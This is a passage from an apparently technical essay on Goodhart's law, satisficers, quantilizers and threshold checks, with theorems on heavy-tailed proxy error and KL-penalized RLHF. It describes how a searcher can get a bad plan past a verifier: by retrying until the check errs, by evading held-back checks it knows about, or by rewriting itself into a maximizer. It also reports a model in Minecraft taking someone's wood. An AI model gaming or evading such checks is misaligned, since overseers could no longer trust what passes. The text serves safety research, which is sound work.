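The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the baseline. Taylor suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, but designers would have to learn those weights from examples. Suppose a learned model of the dispatcher gives the disaster a probability of one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. The model's baseline cost is then 0.1, and a quantilizer with q = 0.001 can have an expected cost of 100. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) studied a related safeguard,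 which penalizes an agent for diverging from a trusted policy. They showed that it becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the agent is kept close to a Bayesian prediction of the trusted policy instead of the policy itself. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a comment on Forethought's newsletter.

The bound also multiplies any harm the baseline already does. If the dispatcher's ordinary plans do 5 units of harm on average, through late parcels and dented vans, the bound at q = 0.001 is 5,000, which is more than the harm from the disaster. Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

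Quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games when they quantilize again at every move. Suppose a catastrophe requires six unusual steps in a row, and the dispatcher who serves as the baseline would take each step one time in ten. The dispatcher completes the sequence once in a million attempts. An agent that picks from the top 10% at each move, and ranks the unusual step highest every time, completes it on every attempt. Each step is only ten times likelier than under the baseline, but over six steps this makes the catastrophe a million times likelier.

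The natural fix is to apply q once, to whole policies. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of this for finite Markov decision processes, models in which each action leads to a new state with some probability. But researchers on SatisfIA, a project on agents that do not maximize, point out that the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so naive quantilization, which ranks every policy, soon becomes intractable.

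### Searchers with another aim

A searcher that draws from the baseline has no preference among accepted plans. Most searchers have one, if only for plans that take little effort to find or carry out. Let W(s) measure how well plan s meets this preference, whether it is for low effort or for some other aim. The searcher then looks for the plan with the highest W among those with U(s) ≥ c.

Suppose the searcher can vary plans in small steps and is considering one with U well above c. If some small change would raise W, the searcher will make it, because a small loss of U still leaves U above c. It can stop only where no small change raises W, or where the next step would take U below c. So if the threshold prevents it from raising W further, it ends on the boundary of the accepted set, where U = c.

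An example adapted from a comment on *All I know is Goodhart* shows what can happen to anything the criterion leaves out. Two goods, x and y, share a pool of resources, so that x + y ≤ 20. The intended value is x + 2y, but y has always been 10, so nobody has noticed that it matters, and the formal value is just x. At the start, x is 2 and the intended value is 22. Raising x to 10 lifts the intended value to 30, but raising x to 20 forces y down to 0 and lowers the intended value to 20, which is less than it was at the start.

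Suppose the maximizer is replaced by a searcher that only has to meet x ≥ 12 and wants to keep as much of the pool as possible for itself. It keeps 20 - x - y, which is largest when x = 12 and y = 0, so the intended value is 12. A searcher that wanted what the designers want would choose x = 12 and y = 8, for an intended value of 28. Both exactly meet the threshold, so the 16-point difference comes from y, which the hostile searcher sets to zero because the criterion does not include y.

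Not every searcher ends on the boundary. If the plan it would choose anyway already passes, the threshold doesn't affect its choice. A proposer that earns a fee for each logged parcel will go well past 20. If the last stop on a round takes two parcels, the total may jump from 19 to 21. A searcher may also overshoot when adding formal value takes almost no effort, as in the depot yard. And a searcher that can't predict its score exactly will leave a margin.

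Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the tendency to end up at such extremes edge instantiation. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* describes it as an optimizer finding a weird or extreme solution when its objective is imperfectly specified, and treats it as basically the same phenomenon as extremal and causal Goodhart. A threshold limits the pressure on U, but the searcher then goes to extremes in W. A commenter on the post reports that Claude Sonnet, a language model playing Minecraft, took wood from someone's house when asked to collect wood. When asked to protect a player, it kept teleporting to the player's position and building walls around them. These are anecdotes, but neither plan required an unusually large amount of wood or protection.

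### Handing the choice to a maximizer

Some accepted plans leave the work to another agent. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* bases its argument on an inequality, where E denotes an expected value:

E(U, if some agent maximizes U) ≥ E(U, if some agent satisfices U).

A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So if a satisficer has any strategy that clears the bar, becoming a maximizer and then choosing a strategy clears it too. Armstrong allows one exception, for cases where other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers. Raising the bar is therefore a poor way to rule out becoming a maximizer, because that plan will be among the last to fail, like the disaster in the million-plan example.

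A commenter replied that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer would itself meet the requirement, whereas remaining a satisficer might not. Another commenter gave an example in which remaining a satisficer falls short. Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips. On a game show, she gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected total is (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would refuse the nine and get ten, which raises her expected total to (8 + 10) / 2 = 9 and meets the target, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

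Sally's trouble comes from choosing one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she would plan to refuse the nine and not need to rewrite anything. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer would already behave as a maximizer in many situations. Another reader replied that when several strategies meet the target, the agent can still choose among them with its original tie-breaking rule, so it stays closer to a satisficer than a pure maximizer would.

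Other replies change what satisfies the agent. Armstrong's agent wants the expected number of paperclips to be at least nine, so it would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which has an expected value of ten. An agent that counts no paperclip beyond the ninth would see almost no value in that gamble and would have little use for a maximizer that takes it. Armstrong answered that this agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function. He had also tried requiring the agent never to let its expected total fall below the target, but such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, so that it could not receive bad news.

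The inequality shows that the plan passes, but not that the satisficer would "want" it, as the title says. Whether the satisficer picks the plan depends on the searcher, and one that takes the easiest route may well pick it. It could also build a separate resource-gathering maximizer, which one commenter thought the likelier danger because the helper might carry on after the satisficer had stopped. A quantilizer is less likely to do either because, as MIRI notes, maximizing is an effective way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize. If the dispatcher would delegate to a maximizer once in a billion plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 would do so at most once in a million.

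### Trying until the check passes

The discussion so far assumes that the verifier is never wrong about the formal value. Many practical checks measure a plan on a sample of cases and accept it if the result looks good enough, so they sometimes pass a plan whose true formal value is below the threshold.

Suppose the check wrongly accepts 1% of bad plans. If a proposer submits n bad plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 - 0.99ⁿ. This is about one half after 69 tries and 95% after 300. A proposer can therefore get a bad plan accepted through repeated attempts, without being clever or hostile. A cleverer one could look for the kinds of plan that the check tends to misjudge.

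Bad proposals make up a larger share of the accepted set when good ones are rare. Consider a check that accepts every good proposal and 1% of bad ones. If one proposal in a thousand is good, then out of 100,000 proposals about 100 good ones and 999 bad ones pass, so about 91% of the accepted set is bad.

A sound proof checker never passes a plan whose formal value is below the bar, however many times the proposer tries, because no valid proof exists that the plan clears it. More tries still give the proposer more true proofs to choose from. If the checker has a bug, more tries would also help the proposer find it, and the proposer has to find it only once.

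Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a way to keep the risk of a false pass bounded over an unlimited number of tries. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program, due to Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Their version replaces the proof with a statistical test of whether the new version beats the current one on a declared score. The designers choose a total risk δ, such as 5%, and the k-th test may use only a share of it:

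α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)).

The shares are 2.5% for the first test, about 0.83% for the second and about 0.00006% for the 300th, and they never add up to more than δ. The chance of any false acceptance is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it is also at most δ. Each test needs more evidence as a result, but the amount rises slowly. For score differences between -1 and 1, a formula from Wu and colleagues gives about 2,400 paired observations at the first test and about 5,600 at the 300th to confirm an improvement of 0.1 nine times out of ten.

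Looking at the same test repeatedly is another way to get many tries, since the proposer could stop as soon as random variation favours it. A test that stays valid however often anyone checks it is called anytime-valid. One such test works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λX for each new comparison, where X is the new version's score minus the old one's and λ is a fraction fixed in advance. If the new version is no better, the bets at best break even on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, so the system can accept the new version as soon as the stake reaches 1/α.

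Wu and colleagues attach conditions that a strong proposer would test. Fresh evidence must be gathered after the candidate is final. Failed and interrupted attempts must count, and a restart must not reset the counter. The proposer must have no way to rewrite the evaluator or the record of how much of the allowed risk has been used. In their simulations, a system adjusted the settings of a numerical integration method. When it adopted any change that looked good on eight quick comparisons, 76.5% of runs at one of the two accuracy levels tested accepted at least one change that had no effect or was harmful.

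*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds on this design for AI agents that edit their own "harness", the instructions and settings around a fixed language model. The method runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, estimates a lower limit on the improvement, and subtracts an allowance for how the edit itself changes the results. If the remainder is worse than a small tolerance, the agent keeps the old harness. The method also allots its risk budget in shrinking amounts, and the paper shows that one obvious schedule for doing this adds up to 1.69 times the intended total.

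The paper leaves open whether its gate is safe against a strong proposer. Each statistical tool in the gate is sound under its own assumptions, but the combination may not stay safe when the agent generates its own proposals and might exploit slack in the test. In a trial on 52 software-repair tasks, the gate accepted no edits. That run solved 36 tasks, against 29 for a control run with the same configuration. The gap of seven came from chance, and a gate that only compared the two totals could have accepted an edit because of it. The gap is also larger than the gain of five that the paper attributes to its full set of algorithms, which rests on single runs too.

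Both designs control only errors about the declared score, so the yard plan would still pass.

### A second check held back

*Detect Goodhart and shut down* adapts the machine learning practice of testing a model on data it wasn't trained on. It proposes describing the goal in many overlapping ways, giving the planner only some of the descriptions, and testing the resulting plan against the rest. For the request "bring me some coffee", the planner's goal might be hot coffee on the desk within five minutes. The held-back conditions might be that nobody makes a loud noise, energy use stays normal, and the plan uses the kettle and the coffee in the cupboard. A plan that meets these conditions without having been optimized for them is probably ordinary.

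In the courier firm, fuel use would be a good held-back condition, because the driver in the yard burns no fuel. In the million-plan example with the higher bar, suppose a second check rejects the disastrous plan 99 times in 100 and passes every good plan. If the firm does nothing after a rejection, the random searcher's average rises from -91 to 0.9 × 10 - 0.001 × 1,000 = 8. A hostile searcher that has no information about the check averages -10 instead of -1,000.

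These gains depend on the proposer not knowing about the fuel check. A proposer that knows about it can have the driver complete the route with every parcel still in the van. The post identifies this as the main flaw in its proposal: a proposer that knows of the second check will try to get around it. Developers can cause the same failure by revising the goal each time a plan fails until one passes, which amounts to training on the held-back conditions. If the check misses a disaster 1% of the time at random, 300 attempts again give the disaster a 95% chance of getting through. Developers should therefore stop when a plan fails and find out what went wrong.

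The post also tries to build the stop into the agent's own goal, which becomes "pursue the goal if it is correctly specified, otherwise shut down". To check whether the goal is correctly specified, the agent simulates a planner that knows only the original goal and tests that planner's plan against the held-back conditions. The author suggests placing a higher value on shutdown, so that an agent able to rig the test would rig it to shut itself down. The scheme assumes that the simulated planner won't learn that anyone will check its plan, which the author considers reasonable. Commenters thought the agent might still have a motive to influence the result.

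Another commenter argued that there is no structural difference between a clever, unexpected solution and one that exploits a loophole, so a system that blocks loopholes will block cleverness too. The author replied that a loophole exploits a difference between the stated goal and the real one, and that a held-back condition can detect this if it describes something people want. This works for "no loud noise" but less well for "use the kettle", which mostly reflects how people expect someone to make coffee.

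### Aiming at a value instead of clearing a bar

SatisfIA's agents pursue "aspirations". In the simplest case, the agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target, whereas a satisficer accepts anything above it. In the pink-car example, the agent might aim for a probability of exactly 0.95, so the plan that spends vast resources to go higher would miss the target. Armstrong's maximizer would also miss it if its expected total is too high.

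SatisfIA proves that, if the agent's model of the world is correct, it can hit any target t between the lowest expected total a and the highest expected total b that any policy achieves. In the simplest proof, the agent pursues the maximum with probability (t - a) / (b - a) and the minimum otherwise, which averages exactly t. This strategy can be disastrous, since an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial global temperature could meet that target on average by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The mixtures that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013 also rely on the fact that an acceptable average can include unacceptable outcomes.

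The project's actual algorithm tries to avoid extreme actions. In each state it chooses two moderate actions, one at or below the target and one at or above it, and randomizes between them so that the average equals the target. It then adjusts the target for the state it reaches. In one of the project's examples, an agent can walk to a market and buy one or two packs of three apples. To get five apples on average, it can buy one pack with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3. It never brings home exactly five apples, but both options are ordinary purchases.

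The target can also be a range, which leaves more policies to choose from but does not rule out the yard plan. If the courier firm accepts only plans that log between 20 and 22 parcels, it rejects a plan to scan the whole depot but still accepts a plan to scan 21 parcels in the yard. A range limits how extreme the formal value can be, but it does not restrict any other feature of the plan.

SatisfIA's researchers want a hard-coded decision rule, rather than any learned or unverified component, to make the remaining choice. The rule would favour safe policies, for example by limiting how much the agent changes its environment or how widely the results vary. In the million-plan example, a known rule would pick from the accepted set. Such a rule could exclude a disaster that involves great upheaval, but it too relies on measurements. A rule that favours plans with little effect on the world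 would select the yard plan over an honest round, since the van hardly moves.

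## What happens as the threshold rises: heavy-tailed and light-tailed error

Raising the threshold can help or hurt a random searcher, depending on how common large errors are in the baseline distribution compared with large intended values.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the average intended value of the options that clear a threshold t,

E[V | X + V ≥ t],

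and asked what happens to it as t grows. They note that this could model a satisficing agent that takes random acceptable actions, like the searcher that draws from the accepted set in baseline proportions. (Their other theorems concern a policy that pays a penalty for departing from a trusted baseline.) The results first appeared in a 2023 post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, and its technical sequel, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*.

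Both theorems about thresholds assume that X and V are independent, so an option's intended value gives no information about its error. Under this assumption, a random accepted option is on average at least as good as a random option from the baseline. If the error is fixed at some value x, the criterion accepts the options with V ≥ t - x, and discarding the lowest values of V cannot lower the average. Since this holds for every x, it holds overall. This argument does not show how much better than the baseline the accepted options are.

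### How much the criterion favours good options

An option with intended value v passes if its error X is at least t - v. A good option therefore needs a smaller error than a poor one, and how much this improves its chance of passing depends on the tail of X.

At a threshold of 4, an option with V = 1 needs an error X of at least 3 to pass, while an option with V = 0 needs at least 4. If X is a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the better option is about 43 times as likely to pass. If X instead has a power-law tail, with P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, the better option is only (4/3)³, or about 2.4, times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 100, the better option is more than 10⁴³ times as likely to pass with normal error, but only about 3% more likely with power-law error.

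The 2023 post explains the difference by comparing the most likely ways to reach a high total. A normal variable that is more than 4 standard deviations above its mean has less than a 1% chance of being more than 5 above, so with normal error the most likely way to reach a high total is to combine a fairly large V with a fairly large X. With the power-law error, a value above 100 has a 97% chance of also being above 101, so the most likely way is an ordinary V with an enormous X.

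### Theorem 6: light-tailed error

Theorem 6 of Kwa and colleagues has three conditions:

- X and V are independent.
- P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows. The tail of X then falls faster than any exponential, and does so without large jumps.
- V has a finite mean and no upper bound.

The average V of the accepted options then grows without limit. The tail of V can have any shape, heavy or light.

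The proof picks any level c and compares options with V below c to options with V above c + 1. To clear the threshold t, the low options need an error of at least t - c, while an error of t - c - 1 is enough for the high ones. By the second condition, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare compared with the smaller one as t grows. High options exist because V has no upper bound, so among the options that clear the threshold, they eventually outnumber the low ones by any factor. The average V therefore ends up above c, and since c was arbitrary, it grows without bound as t rises.

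### Theorem 5: heavy-tailed error

Theorem 5 also has three conditions:

- X and V are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*. If X₁ and X₂ are two independent draws of X, then P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows. In other words, when the sum of two draws is very large, it is almost always because one of them is. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and power laws and the lognormal distribution both qualify.
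- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. Formally, tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p > 1.

The average V of the accepted options then returns to E[V], the baseline average.

The proof divides the possible values of V into four regions, using a boundary h that grows much more slowly than t. With the power-law error, h could be the square root of t, so h = 100 when t = 10,000.

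- **V below -h.** Such options were rare in the baseline, and they need an even larger error than the others to pass, so they contribute almost nothing.
- **V between -h and h.** Nearly all the baseline options are here. The tail of X is so flat that they all pass at nearly the same rate, within about 3% in the example. The average V in this region therefore hardly changes.
- **V between h and t - h.** Here V and X must both be fairly large. A subexponential error makes this much less likely than one enormous error.
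- **V above t - h.** These are the excellent options that pass almost on their own merits. The third condition ensures that they are too rare to affect the average.

The third condition includes a factor of t because options in the last region have a V of about t, so even a few of them can raise the average. A heavier tail on the error is therefore not enough to make selection useless. For example, suppose P(V > v) = 1/v^3.5 and P(X > x) = 1/x³, both for values of at least 1. The error has the heavier tail, but only by a factor of √t, so the theorem does not apply. At t = 10,000, about one accepted option in a hundred is accepted because of its high V, and these options raise the average V to about 140, from a baseline of 1.4.

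### Numbers for a normal intended value

If V and X are both standard normal, then U has a variance of 2, and V accounts on average for half of any given score. Accepted options at t = 4 have an average score of about 4.4, so their average V is about 2.2.

For the power-law error, start from the advantage that an option with V = v has over one with V = 0, which is

(t / (t - v))³ ≈ 1 + 3v/t

when v is small compared with t. To get the average V of accepted options, weight each v by this factor. V has mean 0 and variance 1, so

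E[V | U ≥ t] ≈ E[V · (1 + 3V/t)] = E[V] + 3·E[V²]/t = 3/t.

This gives about 0.3 at t = 10 and 0.03 at t = 100. The approximation is poor at low thresholds, where the exact integral gives 1.1 at t = 4.

| Threshold t | Error | Share that passes | Average V | Average overshoot, U - t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | normal | 1 in 430 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | power law | 1 in 36 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | normal | 1 in 1.3 trillion | 5.1 | 0.2 |
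| 10 | power law | 1 in 940 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| 100 | normal | 1 in 10¹⁰⁸⁸ | 50 | 0.02 |
| 100 | power law | 1 in a million | 0.03 | 50 |

With the power-law error, the average V peaks at about 1.3 near t = 3 and then declines. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this kind of turning point the "hacking threshold". Designers who tested thresholds only up to 3 would see the average V rise steadily.

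Under the conditions of Theorem 6, options that pass a high threshold are excellent, but at t = 10 a searcher that samples from the baseline would need over a trillion attempts to find one. With the power-law error, it would need fewer than a thousand attempts to find an option that passes. If a search clears a very demanding threshold surprisingly quickly, large errors are a likely explanation.

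Kwa and colleagues tested the theorems on artificial data by drawing N options, keeping the one with the highest U, and repeating this 100 times for each N up to 65,536. Keeping the best of N is much like setting a threshold that one option in N passes. With normal error, V rose steadily with N. With lognormal error or either of two heavy-tailed Student t errors, V typically rose and then began to fall once N reached about 100 to 1,000, even though the error's standard deviation was only half that of V. V began to fall at a much larger N when V was also heavy-tailed and the error was only somewhat more so. With the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, V never rose significantly above the baseline.

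### How far past the bar

With normal error, accepted options lie just past the threshold t, and the overshoot shrinks to about 2/t as t rises.

When the error follows a power law, accepted options clear the threshold t by an average amount that grows in proportion to t. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the fact that when a power-law variable exceeds x, its average excess is proportional to x. If the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³, the average excess is x/2. An accepted option with intended value v has an error of at least t - v, so it clears the threshold by (t - v)/2 on average. Since v is small compared with t for most accepted options, the overall average is about t/2. When the threshold is high, half of the accepted options score at least 26% above it, and one in eight scores at least double.

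By the same formula, better accepted options have lower scores on average, so ranking the accepted options by score would tend to put the better ones further down the list. At t = 10, the average score is 15 for accepted options with V = 0 and 14 for those with V = 2.

A searcher that prefers lower U among the options that clear the threshold ends close to the threshold, whatever the tail of the error, but this hardly raises V. With the power-law error, options that score exactly 10 have an average V of about 0.4, compared with 0.3 for all options that score at least 10.

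### Error that falls between the theorems

Neither theorem covers an exponential tail, such as P(X > x) = e^(-x). Theorem 5 does not apply because the tail is light, and Theorem 6 does not apply because P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) is always 1/e, or about 0.37, which fails its second condition. At any high threshold, an option with V = 1 is e times as likely to pass as one with V = 0. If V is standard normal, the average V of accepted options approaches 1 as the threshold rises.

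El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result for a V spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once the threshold exceeds 1, the average V of accepted options stays constant, near 1 if the errors are small and near the baseline average of 0.5 if they are large. Raising the threshold further only makes the search longer.

They also simulated lognormal error with the same V and found that the average V rose, fell, and then rose again to a higher level than before. They were not sure the computation was reliable and could not analyse the case mathematically. Theorem 5 covers this case because the lognormal distribution is subexponential and V is bounded. The average V must therefore eventually return to 0.5 as the threshold rises.

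### What "catastrophic" means

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses "catastrophic" to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a machine learning model loses its skill at one task when it learns another, as its authors explain in a reply to a comment. The model does not become much worse than random at the old task. Similarly, catastrophic Goodhart means that selection does no better than the baseline. Under the paper's assumptions, it cannot drive V towards minus infinity.

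How bad this is depends on the baseline. If a courier firm's baseline is a competent dispatcher, returning to the average plan wastes the search but still delivers the parcels as usual. The 2023 post considers a worse case, in which people ask an untrusted AI for research on AI alignment. Its simple model samples random strings of 10,000 bits and keeps those that human raters score highly. The average string is worthless, so selected strings that are no better than average are useless.

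El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when the correlation between U and V among the top-scoring options goes to zero, so that further selection is useless, and *strong* when it becomes negative, so that further selection is harmful. The law is strong when V is bounded and the error follows a power law. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adopts this distinction.

In this case, V rises as the threshold goes up, then falls back to the baseline average but no lower, so the harm is the loss of earlier gains. Correlation can also mislead in the other direction. When U and V are both normal, the correlation among top scorers goes to zero, but V keeps growing, as in the table.

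El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the cases where harm starts early. If the correlation between U and V in ordinary data is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² - 1) can be counter-productive. By this rule, a correlation of 0.9 allows selecting roughly the top half, 0.99 allows the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995. The rule isn't universal, since in their example with power laws for both V and X the harm began only when selecting about one option in four million, but it does show that a high correlation in ordinary data provides little reassurance.

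One remedy is to combine several independent evaluations. A commenter on the 2023 post suggested averaging them but warned that real independence is hard to achieve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that an average is as heavy-tailed as its heaviest-tailed component. Averaging ten independent errors with the tail 1/x³ makes a very large error about 100 times rarer, but the tail keeps the same shape, so V still falls as 3/t at high thresholds. The median of three evaluations has a large error only if at least two of them do, so its tail is about 3/x⁶. Very high scores become much rarer, but V would still decline as about 6/t at high enough thresholds.

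### When error depends on intended value

Without independence, the accepted options can be worse than the baseline on average. Independence is also doubtful in practice. According to the 2023 post, complicated, highly optimized plans are likely to have both larger effects on the world and larger evaluation errors. In the courier firm, the largest errors come from plans in which the driver never leaves the depot and V is zero.

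Thomas, who co-wrote the post, guessed in a comment that a weaker condition might prevent catastrophic Goodhart: the error should be light-tailed for each value of V, provided V is not too badly behaved. Kwa and colleagues later gave an example that shows the limits of such conditions. V is a standard normal variable. When V is between -1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4; otherwise the error is zero. The proxy is unbiased and its error is light-tailed for every V, but raising the threshold does not make V grow without limit. An option with V outside that range has no error to help it, so it passes only if V itself is above the threshold. At a threshold of 10, such options are far rarer than options with V between -1 and 1 and an error of 9 or 10. Almost every option accepted at a high threshold therefore has a V between -1 and 1.

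The paper gives the limit of the average V as 0, but the correct limit is 1. Within the band, options with a higher V need a smaller error, and with a normal error this advantage grows with the threshold. The average V is about 0.57 at t = 10 and 0.96 at t = 100. These averages exceed the baseline of 0, so the example shows a ceiling on V rather than a return to the baseline.

Moving the noisy band so that errors occur only when V lies between -3 and -2 makes the outcome worse than the baseline. At t = 10, almost every accepted option comes from this band, and the average V is about -2.2. The proxy is still unbiased, and neither V nor the error is heavy-tailed.

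El-Mhamdi and Hoang show with an example that the average V of the options that clear the threshold can go to minus infinity as the threshold rises. In the example, V is never positive and lower values are exponentially rarer. For each V, the error has mean 0 and the same variance, but its tail is a power law that gets slightly heavier as V gets lower. A higher threshold therefore favours options with heavier-tailed errors, which have lower V.

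They also simulated a recommender system that adjusts its suggestions according to a user's replies. The proxy underestimated how far past suggestions would shift the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the correlation between proxy and true score was 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. They kept the simulation deliberately simple and present it as only suggestive.

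Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption for two families of distributions. In the first, V and X are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. At high thresholds,

E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

When a = b = 1 and c = 0, this equals t/2, as in the table. They assume that V varies more than the error (a > b), which guarantees that a + c is positive, so V grows with the threshold. They call this outcome *benign* because V keeps growing even though the correlation among top scorers vanishes.

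The formula also covers cases outside that assumption. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = -1.5, it gives -t/4, so V falls steadily as the threshold rises. But a + c is the covariance between V and U in the baseline, so this can happen only if the proxy was already negatively correlated with the goal. Under joint normality, the designers could have seen that correlation in ordinary data.

In the second family, the average V falls almost to its minimum at high thresholds. V is exponential with mean 1, so it is never below 0. The error is a power law overall, but low values of V tend to come with large errors. With settings that make the overall error tail 1/x³, as before, the average V at a high threshold t is about 1/t³, or one millionth at t = 100. If V and X had the same distributions but were independent, the average at t = 100 would be about 1.03. Knowing the exact distribution of the error would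 not be enough to distinguish these cases.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome "strong", a term they redefine to mean that V falls to its minimum. They also found that in this family, V falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Heavier tails are worse when V and the error are independent, but not necessarily when they are dependent.

### Tails when the criterion is a proof

A proof that U(s) ≥ c concerns one particular plan, whose U and V are fixed. Nothing is drawn at random, so it is not obvious which distribution would have the tail.

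El-Mhamdi and Hoang also start with a set of proposals that each have a true score. They then add a probability distribution over the proposals, because terms like "correlation" have no meaning without one. The tail of the error therefore depends on that distribution as well as on the plans. In the courier firm, large errors are very rare among the dispatcher's plans but may be common when every possible plan is equally likely, even though the checker and the set of possible plans are the same. Designers who claim that their error is light-tailed need to say which process would generate the plans, because the claim may not hold for a proposer that generates them differently.

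A finite set of plans also has a largest error, so strictly speaking it cannot have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over that range. The theorems then describe what happens as the threshold rises through the range, but not at the end of it. There, only the top-scoring plan clears the threshold, and the result is that plan's V. If the threshold rises above every score, no plan clears it.

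Raising the threshold slightly can turn a useful filter into one that does worse than no filter, even when the distribution has no tail. An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has only three possible outputs. Two of them each have a 49% chance of appearing, with true values of 0.9 and 0.6 and proxy scores of 0.62 and 0.48. The third appears 2% of the time, has a true value of 0.4 and scores 0.64. Without a threshold, the average true value is 0.743. A threshold of 0.6 accepts the first and third outputs, and a random accepted output is worth 0.88 on average. A threshold of 0.63 accepts only the third, which is worth 0.4.

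*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy does worse than the present level of performance unless the designers specify the proxy in an astronomical number of bits. For finite sets of policies and outcomes, the paper also shows that a proxy specified in a modest number of bits can beat the present level if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. For a random searcher, a moderate threshold might have a similar effect to limiting capabilities, by stopping selection before it reaches the few plans where the proxy fails.

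Rescaling the score does not help when a plan only has to clear a threshold. Kwa and colleagues observe that a bounded or light-tailed reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart when an agent maximizes reward minus a penalty. But a threshold criterion uses the score only to decide whether a plan passes. If designers replace both U and the threshold with their logarithms, extreme scores shrink but the same plans pass. Capping every score at the threshold also leaves the set of passing plans unchanged.

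The theorems also describe only the average accepted plan, and the average matters less when the proposer has its own aims. With normal error and a threshold of 4, about one accepted plan in 850 is worse than the baseline average, compared with about 49% with power-law error and a threshold of 100. A light tail protects a random searcher by making bad accepted plans rare, but a hostile proposer would only have to search longer to find one.

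## Why staying close to a trusted baseline can fail under heavy-tailed error

A threshold leaves the searcher free to choose any plan that clears it. Developers of language models have usually instead rewarded their searcher for a high U and penalized it for departing from a process they trust.

### The penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers start with a base model that has learned to predict text. People compare samples of its answers, and the developers fit a reward model that predicts these judgements and gives any answer a score, which plays the part of U. They then adjust the language model to maximize

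E[U under π] - β · D(π‖π₀).

Here π is the model's policy, the probability that it produces each output, π₀ is the base model's policy, and β is the penalty per nat of KL divergence. Some developers adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues describe the purpose of limiting the divergence as keeping the model near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its errors should be small.

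In the courier firm, the search program would incur a penalty for every departure from the dispatcher's habits. The penalty for submitting the yard plan every morning would be large, because the dispatcher would almost never write that plan.

When a best policy exists, it gives each output s a probability proportional to π₀(s) · e^(U(s)/β). With β = 1, an output that scores 2 points more than another gains a factor of e², about 7.4, in relative probability. Since U = V + X, the factor e^(U/β) equals e^(V/β) times e^(X/β), so lowering β strengthens the effect of both V and X. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* derives the same split for a score that mixes true acceptability with a spurious component, and gives a two-output example in which training lowers the rate of acceptable outputs.

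### Theorem 1: a large gain for almost no divergence

Let Q be any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues states that for any M and any ε > 0, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and D(P‖Q) < ε.

The proof builds P from Q using a constant c (unrelated to the threshold c of earlier sections) and a point t far out in the tail. P gives the outcomes beyond t a total probability of c/t and shares the rest among the other outcomes, keeping Q's proportions within each group. Every outcome beyond t is worth more than t, so together they add at least (c/t) · t = c to P's mean, however rare they are under Q.

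Take a baseline with P(U > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, which has a mean of 1.5, and let c = 10. At t = 1,000, the baseline exceeds t once in a billion draws, while P does so once in a hundred. Outcomes beyond 1,000 average 1,500, so the mean rises by about 0.01 × 1,500 = 15. The divergence is

0.01 · ln(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · ln(0.99) ≈ 0.16 - 0.01 = 0.15 nats.

At t = 1,000,000, one in 100,000 draws from P exceeds t, and those draws average 1.5 million. The mean again rises by 15, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. Raising c to 1,000 at the same t raises the mean by 1,500, with a divergence of about 0.03 nats.

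The divergence needed for a gain of c is roughly (c/t) · ln(1/Q(U > t)). With a heavy tail, ln(1/Q(U > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows. With the exponential tail e^(-x), the logarithm is exactly t, so a gain of 10 requires about 10 nats however large t is. With normal tails, the divergence grows without limit as t grows.

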